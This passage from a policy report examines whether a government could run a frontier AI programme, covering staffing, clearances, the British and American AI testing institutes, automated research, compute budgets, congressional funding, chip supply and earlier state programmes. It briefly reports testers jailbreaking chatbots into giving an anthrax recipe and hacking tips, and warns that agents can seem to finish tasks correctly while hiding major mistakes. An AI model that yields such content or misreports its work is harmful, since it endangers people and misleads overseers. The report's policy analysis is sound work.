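The conclusion that money isn't the obstacle still holds, but annual pay is the wrong thing to measure. The government would need to commit a few tens of billions of dollars in advance, and politicians would have to defend making hundreds of public researchers rich. A useful measure of success would be how many senior researchers stayed after the first large payment. If many of them took it and left, the programme would only have delayed their departure.

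### Hiring, clearance and citizenship

Ordinary federal hiring has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, and in May 2025 the Trump administration set a target of under 80. A top-secret clearance took about eight months in 2024 and 2025. Agencies can overlap parts of the two processes or grant interim access, but a recruit who had to finish one before starting the other would wait nearly a year. By then her knowledge of frontier AI would be badly out of date.

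Delays in security clearance would do most harm if the government required clearance from the day of a takeover, because most existing staff would have to stop work. The government could instead clear people in stages, starting with those who handle the finished model weights. That would leave uncleared people close to the secrets for months, which a government worried about insider espionage might not accept.

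Clearances also normally require American citizenship. The best public data on researchers' origins are in the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, which covers researchers who had papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures don't show how many staff a citizens-only programme would lose, because the sample includes universities and some of these people have since become citizens. Harris and Harris said that Chinese nationals made up "a large fraction" of frontier researchers in American laboratories, but gave no figure.

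US export controls treat permanent residents like citizens, so they can work on controlled technology at a private company, but they usually can't get a clearance to do the same work after the government classifies it. A state could keep many of them by classifying only the weights and the most valuable methods. If it classified everything, some of the best researchers in the world would have to look for work elsewhere, perhaps in a rival country.

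### Consent on both sides

Many researchers chose their employer partly for its aims, and some would refuse to work for the military or for a particular president. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for software to analyse drone footage. Only about a dozen resigned, but Google gave way and let the contract expire.

Opinion has since shifted towards accepting military work. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. That June, four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, joined the US Army Reserve as lieutenant colonels. A programme that defended power grids or developed medicines would attract more people than one that built weapons, though a war could change many researchers' minds about weapons work.

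Unvested shares don't stop every researcher from leaving, and researchers who are already rich are even freer to go. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Deutscher (2026) covered the debate that followed in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*.

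The terms of work might also drive people out. Situational Awareness expected the core team to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in a sealed secure facility and "reduced freedom to leave". Some researchers would accept all of this in an emergency, but keeping them on these terms for five years would be much harder, especially through a change of president.

A state that nationalised every domestic developer would have less to fear from resignations. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. After a general takeover, researchers could leave only for foreign companies, universities, new businesses or retirement, so many would stay. But a researcher who stays only because she has nowhere better to go can work slowly or withhold her best ideas, and officials would struggle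 to notice.

Politicians also have to accept the people the programme hires. The people who understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them, and each party distrusts some of those companies. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described how Jason Matheny, an adviser in Joe Biden's White House, used a little-known law to hire AI policy staff. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. Under Donald Trump, the head of the government's AI testing centre apparently lost his post simply because he had once worked at Anthropic.

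### Two governments as employers

Britain and the United States both employ specialists to test frontier models. The British AI Security Institute dates from 2023. Its American counterpart has had three names. It was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The British institute has roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has more than three times the staff of the American centre, which implies that the American centre has about 30 people. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British budget at about £66 million ($88 million) a year, compared with $10 million in the United States.

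Pay doesn't explain the difference in results. The British institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000 ($193,000), almost exactly the top of the American General Schedule, yet it has recruited people who had better offers elsewhere. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard-educated American, chose his job there over one in San Francisco. He leads the team that attacks models' safeguards.

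The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The Indian Express reported that four of the institute's experts got a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot by sending it thousands of automated prompts. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

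ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* also reported the institute's estimate that, since late 2024, the length of the cyber tasks AI models could manage had doubled every 4.7 months. The institute measures length by the time a human expert would need, and requires a model to succeed 80% of the time. Two newer models then exceeded the trend, and the institute's longest task, at 12 hours, was too short to show where they would start to fail.

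Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* cites a September Financial Times report that several of the institute's employees had gone on sick leave because of stress, and that tight schedules for testing unreleased models had damaged morale. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have complained of similar strain, so public employment is probably not the cause. But losing a few experienced people does more damage to an organisation of 100 than to a company of 5,000.

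The American centre has had a much worse year. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lasted four days as director in April before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic (Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*). But the Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing onboarding. Chris Fall, a neuroscientist who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him. Fall resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*).

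NIST, the centre's parent agency, has supplied an acting head ever since. On 30 September it listed the centre's Frontier Assessment and Partnerships teams as not hiring (NIST, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, a large share of the leadership for a group of about 30. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

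The centre had assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro but then stopped publishing. After reports that officials had ordered it to stop, Senator Budd asked the White House about this in June (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The centre had not resumed publishing by November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Some of its work may be secret, so outsiders can't tell how good it is. But Transformer noted that when OpenAI and Anthropic listed the weaknesses outside testers had found in their recent models, they credited several to the British institute and none to the American centre.

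Since the two bodies can offer similar salaries, the American centre's troubles probably come from its small budget, its unstable leadership and political suspicion of people from AI companies. Britain has been more relaxed about such people. In September it made Jade Leung, who once worked at OpenAI, vice-chair of its institute and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Closer ties to the White House could still bring the American centre more money and influence, as some people quoted by AP hoped.

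### Testing models and building them

Britain has shown that a government can recruit excellent AI researchers on public salaries, let them publish unwelcome results, and earn enough trust from companies to see their models early. A state programme would need the same abilities.

Building a model takes more than testing one. Testers receive a finished system and succeed if they find one way to make it misbehave, while the builders had to make data, software and tens of thousands of chips work together for months. The institute's annual budget would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Nothing in the institute's record shows whether its staff could choose among hundreds of possible experiments or rescue a failing training run.

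Someone who takes a pay cut to check on powerful companies may also not want to build an even more powerful system for a government. A hundred such people are enough for a good testing institute, but a state laboratory would need several times as many staff, including engineers who care more about solving technical problems than about public service and who would be the most deterred by a low salary.

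Still, testing skills would make the state a better customer. Hart and colleagues' case for contracting depends on officials who can tell whether a contractor has done the work. Evidence from 2026 suggests that Britain has some such officials and the United States has too few, although most of the AI companies are American.

### Can AI do the research?

These difficulties would matter less if AI systems could replace most of the researchers, and developers say they are making progress towards this. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people supervising, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Anthropic also reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. That fits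 what laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025, when they said that AI already wrote up to half of the code and that they expected it to write 75% by the end of the year.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

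Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) qualified these results, noting that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. In an outside test reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. The agents lacked judgement about whether a result answered the question, and that judgement is also the hardest thing for a state to find.

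A simple calculation shows why the pace of research need not have changed much yet. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with the remaining tasks, the time people spend supervising it, and the wait for chips to run experiments.

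The broadest measure of progress fits this modest estimate. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it rose at about 16 points a year, far short of a sustained doubling of the rate. Narrower skills have improved faster. The British institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubled every eight months, but later shortened this to 4.7 months. Much of the research that AI helped with in August will also affect only next year's models.

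The institute wrote to the prime minister at the end of November that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about where this would lead.

If automation continues, a state would need fewer people. Suppose AI took over nine-tenths of the work of a thousand-person team. The government would have to find only about a hundred researchers who were citizens, could get a clearance and agreed with its aims. Agents also leave written records of what they try, so the laboratory would lose less knowledge when someone resigned. But the state would need the best models to automate the work. A state that seized a leading developer would have them at first, but one that started a new laboratory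 would have to rent them from the companies it hoped to overtake, and the Pentagon has already barred itself from using Anthropic's models.

If automation cut a thousand researchers to a hundred, those who remained would also be harder for outsiders to check. Many of the original thousand might refuse an improper order or report it, so losing most of them could concentrate power in a few hands. Inspectors would have fewer people to interview and far more machine-made records to read. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, warned in an Associated Press interview that an agent can seem to have completed a task correctly despite making a huge mistake along the way, and that only someone who examines every step will notice.

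A government could spend part of its savings on this problem. A hundred independent reviewers at $2 million each would cost $200 million a year, a tenth of the original salary bill. They would need to be good enough to do the research themselves, so the state would have to recruit them from the same small group.

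## Money, chips and electricity

Most of the cost of frontier AI is chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that runs them, while salaries are a small part. A programme has to spend more every year to keep up. In 2026 a few private companies planned to spend more on data centres and equipment, as a share of the economy, than the United States spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. Their plans made it much harder to defend a national project on the grounds that only a state can afford one.

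### How large a national project could be

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power an American "Manhattan Project" for AI could gather. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private companies' computers, and spend about as large a share of GDP as the original Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, which would now be about $122 billion a year. NASA took 0.8% at the peak of Apollo, or about $244 billion. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put both programmes at about 0.4% a year, probably because they included Apollo's less expensive years.

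Berg and Ho then worked out what $244 billion a year would buy over three years. They assumed that four-fifths of the money goes on hardware, that an H100 does 22 billion operations (single additions or multiplications) a second for each dollar it costs, and that new chips improve on this by 30% a year. If the project ran all its chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using a less precise number format that doubles the speed, it would do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

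As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their final estimate was a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4, and 500 times the largest run they knew of, for xAI's Grok 3. The 27 million H100s would be about four and a half times what the five largest American developers together were using at the end of 2025.

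The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, while New York City uses 5.7 on average. Berg and Ho thought the country could supply this, because power companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027. They estimated that building enough new plants would cost about $8 billion. Even at three times that price, the plants would take only a tenth of one year's budget for a programme the size of Apollo.

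### What the estimate depends on

The two calculations agree because an Apollo-sized budget is close to what American companies already looked set to spend on Nvidia's chips. The project would therefore add few chips to the country's total and would mostly take over chips that companies had planned to use. The result depends on the government getting control of those chips.

The estimate also assumes that one training run uses every chip for 100 days, or 27% of a year's computing. OpenAI's final training runs took less than 10% of its research and training budget in 2024. If a national project divided its computing in the same way, its largest run would be about a third of the estimated size, or roughly 7 × 10²⁸ operations, which is still about 175 times as many as Grok 3's training run used.

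The electricity figure may be too low. Berg and Ho list 40% utilisation among its assumptions, but a chip can draw most of its rated power while running at 40% of its top speed. If they scaled the power down to 40% as well, the cluster could need up to 18.5 gigawatts. That is more than twice what New York City uses, and the planned gas plants would supply less than half of it.

Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support, and ignored any rise in chip prices caused by the project's own orders. This is reasonable in a study of physical limits, but a real government would have to win the money and support again every year.

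### What companies already spend

In January 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. By the spring they planned about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. The top of the range fell because Microsoft's outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Adding SpaceX, which owns xAI, could bring the total to $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

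| Project or companies | Spending in one year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, scaled to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four companies, January 2026 plans | at least $640 billion | 2.1% |
| Four companies, spring 2026 plans | about $725 billion | 2.4% |
| Four companies, October 2026 plans | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
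| The four companies and SpaceX | up to $828 billion | 2.7% |

The percentages use a GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure behind Berg and Ho's budgets. The economy has grown since then, so the shares for 2026 are slightly too high. Even so, the four companies planned to spend about six times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP and three times Apollo's. Berg and Ho's larger project would have cost $732 billion over three years, roughly what these companies planned to spend in one year.

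Some of this money is spent on things other than AI, and some is spent outside the United States. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, and much of the rest went to its other businesses. Even two-thirds of the four companies' spending would be 1.6% of GDP, twice the share spent on Apollo.

Investors can also supply large sums quickly. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale. That is two-thirds of the annual budget of a Manhattan-sized programme.

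The claim that only a state can pay therefore has to be narrowed to work that earns nothing. Investors bought Anthropic's shares because they expect customers to pay for its models. They would have little reason to fund a project that kept its best model secret, held computers in reserve for a war, or spent years on safety research with no buyer. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in favour of a public-private AGI consortium, also argues that governments should bear infrastructure risks too long-term for private investors to price. That argument is less convincing now that companies have taken on such risks themselves. By the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

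A state programme would not have to spend as much as the whole industry. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion on its purchase and lease commitments within 12 months, which is 0.23% of US GDP. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that would be nearly $190 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP, and the United States has spent similar shares of its GDP before.

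The government may find it harder to sustain this spending. A bill of $70 billion that doubled every year would reach $560 billion after three years, or 1.8% of today's US GDP. Congress might refuse to pay that much, even if it had readily approved the first payment.

### Asking Congress for the money

Anthropic signed commitments worth $895.4 billion while holding $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. (Mint puts the commitments at $900.9 billion, about half due by the end of 2030.) Anthropic's directors were betting that revenue from future customers would cover the difference. Federal officials cannot legally make that bet, because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend or commit money that Congress has not yet provided.

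Before an agency signs a contract it can't cancel, it normally needs funding for the contract's full value. To sign Anthropic's contracts, it would need nearly a year's defence budget in advance. Otherwise, suppliers would bear the risk that a later Congress cancels their orders, and they would probably charge more or serve other customers first.

Congress usually provides money for one year at a time. For every fiscal year from 1998 to 2026, it passed at least one of its regular spending bills late. When a bill is late, the agencies it funds depend on stopgap laws, which generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and forbid new projects. If a programme's budget needed to rise from $70 billion one year to $140 billion the next, six months under a stopgap law would give it $35 billion instead of $70 billion, and it could not start work on a new data centre.

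If Congress doesn't pass a stopgap law either, much of the government shuts down. During the 43-day shutdown that began in October 2025, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons sent home about 1,400 of its own staff, while the contractors who run its laboratories kept working with money left over from earlier budgets. A contractor-operated AI laboratory with a similar reserve could also get through a few weeks, but a long training run might outlast the reserve.

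Congress can prevent most of this. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors over five years, and a budget law of July 2025 gave the Pentagon about $150 billion to spend over several years. Congress can also approve multi-year contracts, as it does for submarines. These arrangements protect a programme from missed budget deadlines, but not always from delays caused by its own rules. The Hamilton Society essay concedes that added policy requirements and existing permit rules slowed CHIPS Act payments and raised costs.

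Federal buyers also have to treat competing suppliers fairly. A company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the buying agency must usually suspend the work in the meantime. The company can then go to court. In October 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, which is not much longer than a single protest can take.

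Agencies can override the suspension in urgent cases, and Congress could exempt an AI programme altogether. But protests also expose favouritism, and a programme that spent $100 billion a year without them would need another way to catch officials who steer orders to friends.

### Knowing when to stop

A government may also keep funding a programme after it has failed. The Hamilton Society essay proposes spreading the work among states with power plants, districts with defence factories, and research universities, so that their members of Congress defend the consortium across elections. This would help a good programme survive a change of government, but it would also protect a bad one, since voters in those districts would lose jobs if it closed.

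The essay's remedies are independent audits, payment by milestones, and a requirement that Congress renew the consortium every five years. Audits and milestones could work if outsiders choose the tests. Five years is far too long between reviews. Leading clusters have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate they would be nearly a hundred times more powerful after five years. Congress could instead require an annual public comparison with the best outside models, and release the next year's money only if the consortium's models are not falling further behind.

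Investors react much faster. On 29 October 2026, Alphabet had its worst trading day ever: its shares fell almost 13%, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). The next day, the Nasdaq 100 companies together lost more than $1 trillion.

Investors' signals are fast but not always good. Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but investors were worried partly about its search advertising, which is poor evidence of whether its AI research is worth the money. The fall also did not quickly change what companies spent. Amazon and Alphabet kept their plans for 2026 and expected to spend more in 2027. A state's weaker signal is a real disadvantage, but the private signal had not stopped companies from spending by the end of October.

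### Investors can leave too

Supporters of public funding can reply that Congress is unlikely to abandon a national project suddenly. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. OpenAI reduced the size and target price of its latest funding round, reportedly raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

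The companies that build data centres have also become more dependent on lenders and investors. A Reuters analysis cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their businesses in the first nine months of 2026 but made $556.9 billion of capital investments. This was the first time since 2011 that their capital spending had exceeded the cash coming in. Much of that cash comes from advertising and shopping. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) found that growth in both was slowing, in some cases because AI products were taking business from older products.

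But a company keeps the money it has already raised when its share price falls. Anthropic's $131.8 billion would cover almost two years of payments at the rate due over the next 12 months, even without any revenue. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion. Either company could survive a bad month on the stock market more easily than an ordinary agency could survive a shutdown, but several years without new investment would be much harder to survive.

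A state's advantage is therefore greatest in a long slump, when it can keep borrowing after private investors have stopped investing. Even then, it would be short of money, because tax receipts would fall just as the programme needed more from Congress. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Fortune that trouble at the technology companies would spread through the whole market.

### Closing the commercial products

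A state that took over the developers would also have to decide what to do with their customers. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Of that, $16.96 billion came in the third quarter, a pace of about $68 billion a year. These are interim figures, which auditors usually review but don't fully audit. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second.

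OpenAI's figures are less certain. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, put the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, barely changed in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target. OpenAI calculates this unaudited figure itself, combining active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent use. AI shares had fallen in October on a report that the company's revenue was much lower than people believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*).

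Together, the two companies were earning about $118 billion a year. If a government closed their products, it would need nearly a full Manhattan-sized budget to replace that income, before buying any extra chips.

A government that took over an AI company and stopped serving its customers would save little compared with the revenue it lost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $16.3 billion and spent at most $3 billion on computing to serve customers. The government could have given those chips to researchers or stopped paying for them, but either way it would have lost more than five dollars of revenue for every dollar of computing it freed.

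Customers would have to rebuild whatever they run on the models. Cyprus Mail reports that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September. These customers could move to Google or another developer that remained private. If the state took over every American developer and closed all their products, the main alternatives would be foreign models and those whose weights anyone can download. Chinese developers could then gain thousands of customers from a policy meant to keep America ahead.

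A government could reduce the disruption by keeping existing models available for a year or two while sending new chips to researchers. Customers would have time to move, and the state would keep some revenue. But the best customers would probably leave first, as soon as a competitor offered something better. Suppliers would also be affected, because OpenAI is a major customer of both Oracle and Nvidia.

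### Keeping them open

If the state keeps the products, it would own a global software business. Officials would have to set prices that compete with Google's, persuade foreign banks and ministries to send confidential documents to part of the US government, and decide which countries may buy. Some foreign customers would leave no matter what officials promised. The state would also take over advertising in ChatGPT, which recently reached $3 billion in annualised revenue.

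The law would treat a state-owned chatbot differently from a private one. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that the passenger railway Amtrak, which had rejected an artist's billboard, counted as part of the government for free-speech purposes. A private developer may choose which political requests its model refuses, but a company that the government created and controlled could be sued over each choice. Users would also have reason to wonder whether a state-owned model's answers served the party in power.

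Revenue would also remain hard to predict. OpenAI's sales stalled largely because its GPT-6.2 model had a weak launch, leaving the company more than $10 billion a year short of its target. A state-owned developer with a similar shortfall would have to ask taxpayers to cover it or cancel chip orders.

A compromise is to put research under state control and license the finished models to private companies, which would serve customers and pay a royalty. Officials would not need to run sales or support, but they would still decide which models to release. Every release would put valuable weights on more computers outside the programme.

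On money alone, keeping the products open to the public is clearly better, and a government that plans to stay at the frontier for years has little choice but to do so. Closing them makes sense in a short emergency, or when officials think public access is itself the danger.

### Chips from abroad

A state can't quickly buy more chips than the world's factories can make. Nvidia designs its processors in California but relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC now has a factory in Arizona, but its newest processes are still in Taiwan. To print the finest patterns on a chip, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI processors also need stacks of very fast memory. Almost all of it comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron, which makes much of its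 memory in Asia.

The United States has some influence over these companies. ASML's machines contain American technology, for example, and the United States used this to press the Dutch government to restrict sales to China. But withholding parts could only stop ASML from making machines, not make it produce more. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act would not bind a factory in Taiwan and would not change the total number of chips.

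Nationalisation could weaken a developer's ties to its suppliers. When Anthropic went public, TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom were among the companies that bought $26 billion of its shares in a private placement. Suppliers who own part of a customer gain when it grows. If the government bought them out, they would be tied to the programme only by their contracts and might be less interested in giving it their scarcest chips.

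A government can reduce this dependence if it starts early. The Bennett School argues that most parts of the AI supply chain have some alternative, but that finding the alternatives takes more preparation than most policymakers are doing. Officials could stockpile memory, pay for more chipmaking in Arizona, or promise to buy the output of new factories. A factory for advanced chips takes years to build, so none of this would help a programme that began in a crisis.

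Berg and Ho acknowledged that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, and that Nvidia would then be less likely to supply all its hardware. The government would want a crash programme most when it could buy the fewest chips. It would have to rely on chips already in the country, which is the best practical argument for pooling them.

### Power, permits and land

A government has much more control over electricity and land, and companies need its help there. On the October call in which she reported the late deliveries, Microsoft's chief financial officer also said that demand still exceeded supply. The company had money that it could not yet turn into working data centres. In some places, the wait for a grid connection is as long as seven years, according to the Hamilton Society essay. China adds about five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States, according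 to Chessen and Martell, which gives it an advantage.

Power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expected government backing to shorten this considerably. They suggested expanding the sites under development at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania. They calculated that bringing each site up to 7.4 gigawatts would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's.

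They also suggested requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer gives the government a general power to requisition property, so officials would have to use its rules for allocating supplies, and utilities might sue. The Energy Department has a narrower power to order plants to keep running in an emergency, which it has used since May 2025 to stop several old coal plants from closing.

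The federal government doesn't control the whole grid either. Federal regulators can write rules for connecting large users to interstate power lines, but state commissions regulate local utilities, and most of the Texas grid is outside the federal regulators' authority. The president would need Texas's cooperation for Abilene.

Building on federal land avoids some of these obstacles. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land, which matters more now that voters in many places have restricted data centres. The government also owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which has more than 30 gigawatts of generating capacity. A 7.4-gigawatt cluster would use up to a quarter of that, so households and factories in the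 region would need new supplies or face higher prices.

Priority orders are more useful for power equipment than for chips, because some power equipment manufacturers are American. But other buyers of turbines and transformers would wait longer, including utilities replacing storm-damaged equipment.

Chips sitting in storage for lack of power would be an early sign of bad planning. A cluster connected to the grid a year late would be well behind the frontier before it was first used. A competent government would therefore arrange sites and electricity before ordering chips. It could arrange them without nationalising any company, since private developers need the same grid connections and permits.

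## What earlier state technology programmes show

Officials can plan power stations and chip orders years ahead because engineers know what has to be built. Research is harder to plan because nobody knows in advance which experiments will work. Governments have faced this difficulty in large programmes before. The closest precedents for a frontier AI programme are Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative, since both were state AI programmes. The Manhattan Project, the Soviet decision to copy IBM's computers and Operation Warp Speed are comparisons from other fields.

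| Programme | Dates and cost | Aim | Who decided | Who did the work | How officials measured progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46; nearly $2 billion | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | General Leslie Groves, under a small committee | Industrial companies and universities | Amount of bomb material; a test explosion | A tested weapon in July 1945 |
| Soviet Unified System | Decided 1967–69; no reliable total cost | Compatible computers that could run IBM's software | Ministers, over the objections of leading designers | State institutes and factories, with Eastern European allies | Compatibility with IBM; machines built | Thousands of computers, years behind IBM's |
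| Fifth Generation | 1982–93; ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) | Parallel computers that reason by logic | The trade ministry and a new research institute | Researchers on loan from companies | Speed of logical inference; a review after each stage | Working machines with few users |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–93; $1 billion | Machine intelligence, shown in military uses | A succession of Pentagon research managers | Universities, defence contractors and start-ups | Mostly scheduled demonstrations | Useful components, no general machine intelligence |
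| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–21; about $18 billion by the end of 2020 | 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, the first by January 2021 | A scientist and a general, jointly | Drug companies | Clinical trials; doses delivered | Two authorised vaccines in December 2020; slow early vaccination |

The costs are in the money of the time.

### Building a bomb and copying a mainframe

In 1942 physicists thought an atomic bomb was possible but did not know the best way to make its explosive material in quantity. The Manhattan Project, led from that September by the army engineer Leslie Groves, built plants for three methods of enriching uranium and reactors to make plutonium without waiting to learn which method was best. Du Pont built and ran the main reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

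This duplication proved useful in 1944. Los Alamos scientists had hoped to set off a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of the metal into another, as in a gun. Measurements on plutonium from the reactors showed that such a bomb would blow itself apart too early. The laboratory dropped the design that summer and reorganised around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. A smaller group had been working on implosion since 1943, so the laboratory did not have to start from nothing. The implosion bomb worked in its first test a year later.

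Groves could back several methods at once in the Manhattan Project because physical results soon showed which ones worked. The project still missed its original aim, which was to counter a German bomb. Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb test and had never been close to building a bomb.

Soviet officials dealt with uncertainty differently, by copying a design that already existed. In the late 1960s their factories made many kinds of computer that could not run each other's programs. A decree of December 1967 ordered a standard family of machines, and over the next two years officials decided to base it on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Sergei Lebedev, the country's best-known computer designer, was among the opponents of this decision, some of whom wanted to work with the British company ICL instead.

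Copying IBM's computers gave Soviet engineers a clear test of success, which was whether their machines ran IBM's software. But it also meant starting years behind IBM, which announced its next family, System/370, in June 1970, before the first Soviet copies were in use. Boris Malinovsky, an engineer who wrote histories of Soviet computing, blamed the decision to copy for ending a promising line of original designs. Defenders of the decision reply that Soviet industry was already behind in components and software, so a home-grown standard might have done no better. Neither side can prove what would have happened otherwise, but a country can't overtake the leader by copying its last machine.

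### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) spent three years planning the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) before launching it in 1982. MITI and private companies set up a research institute, ICOT, where Kazuhiro Fuchi, a computer scientist from a government laboratory, directed the research throughout. He and his colleagues based the project on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows through a series of logical inferences. The planners thought that a computer with many processors working in parallel could make enough inferences to understand language and solve problems as experts do. They set a target of 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second.

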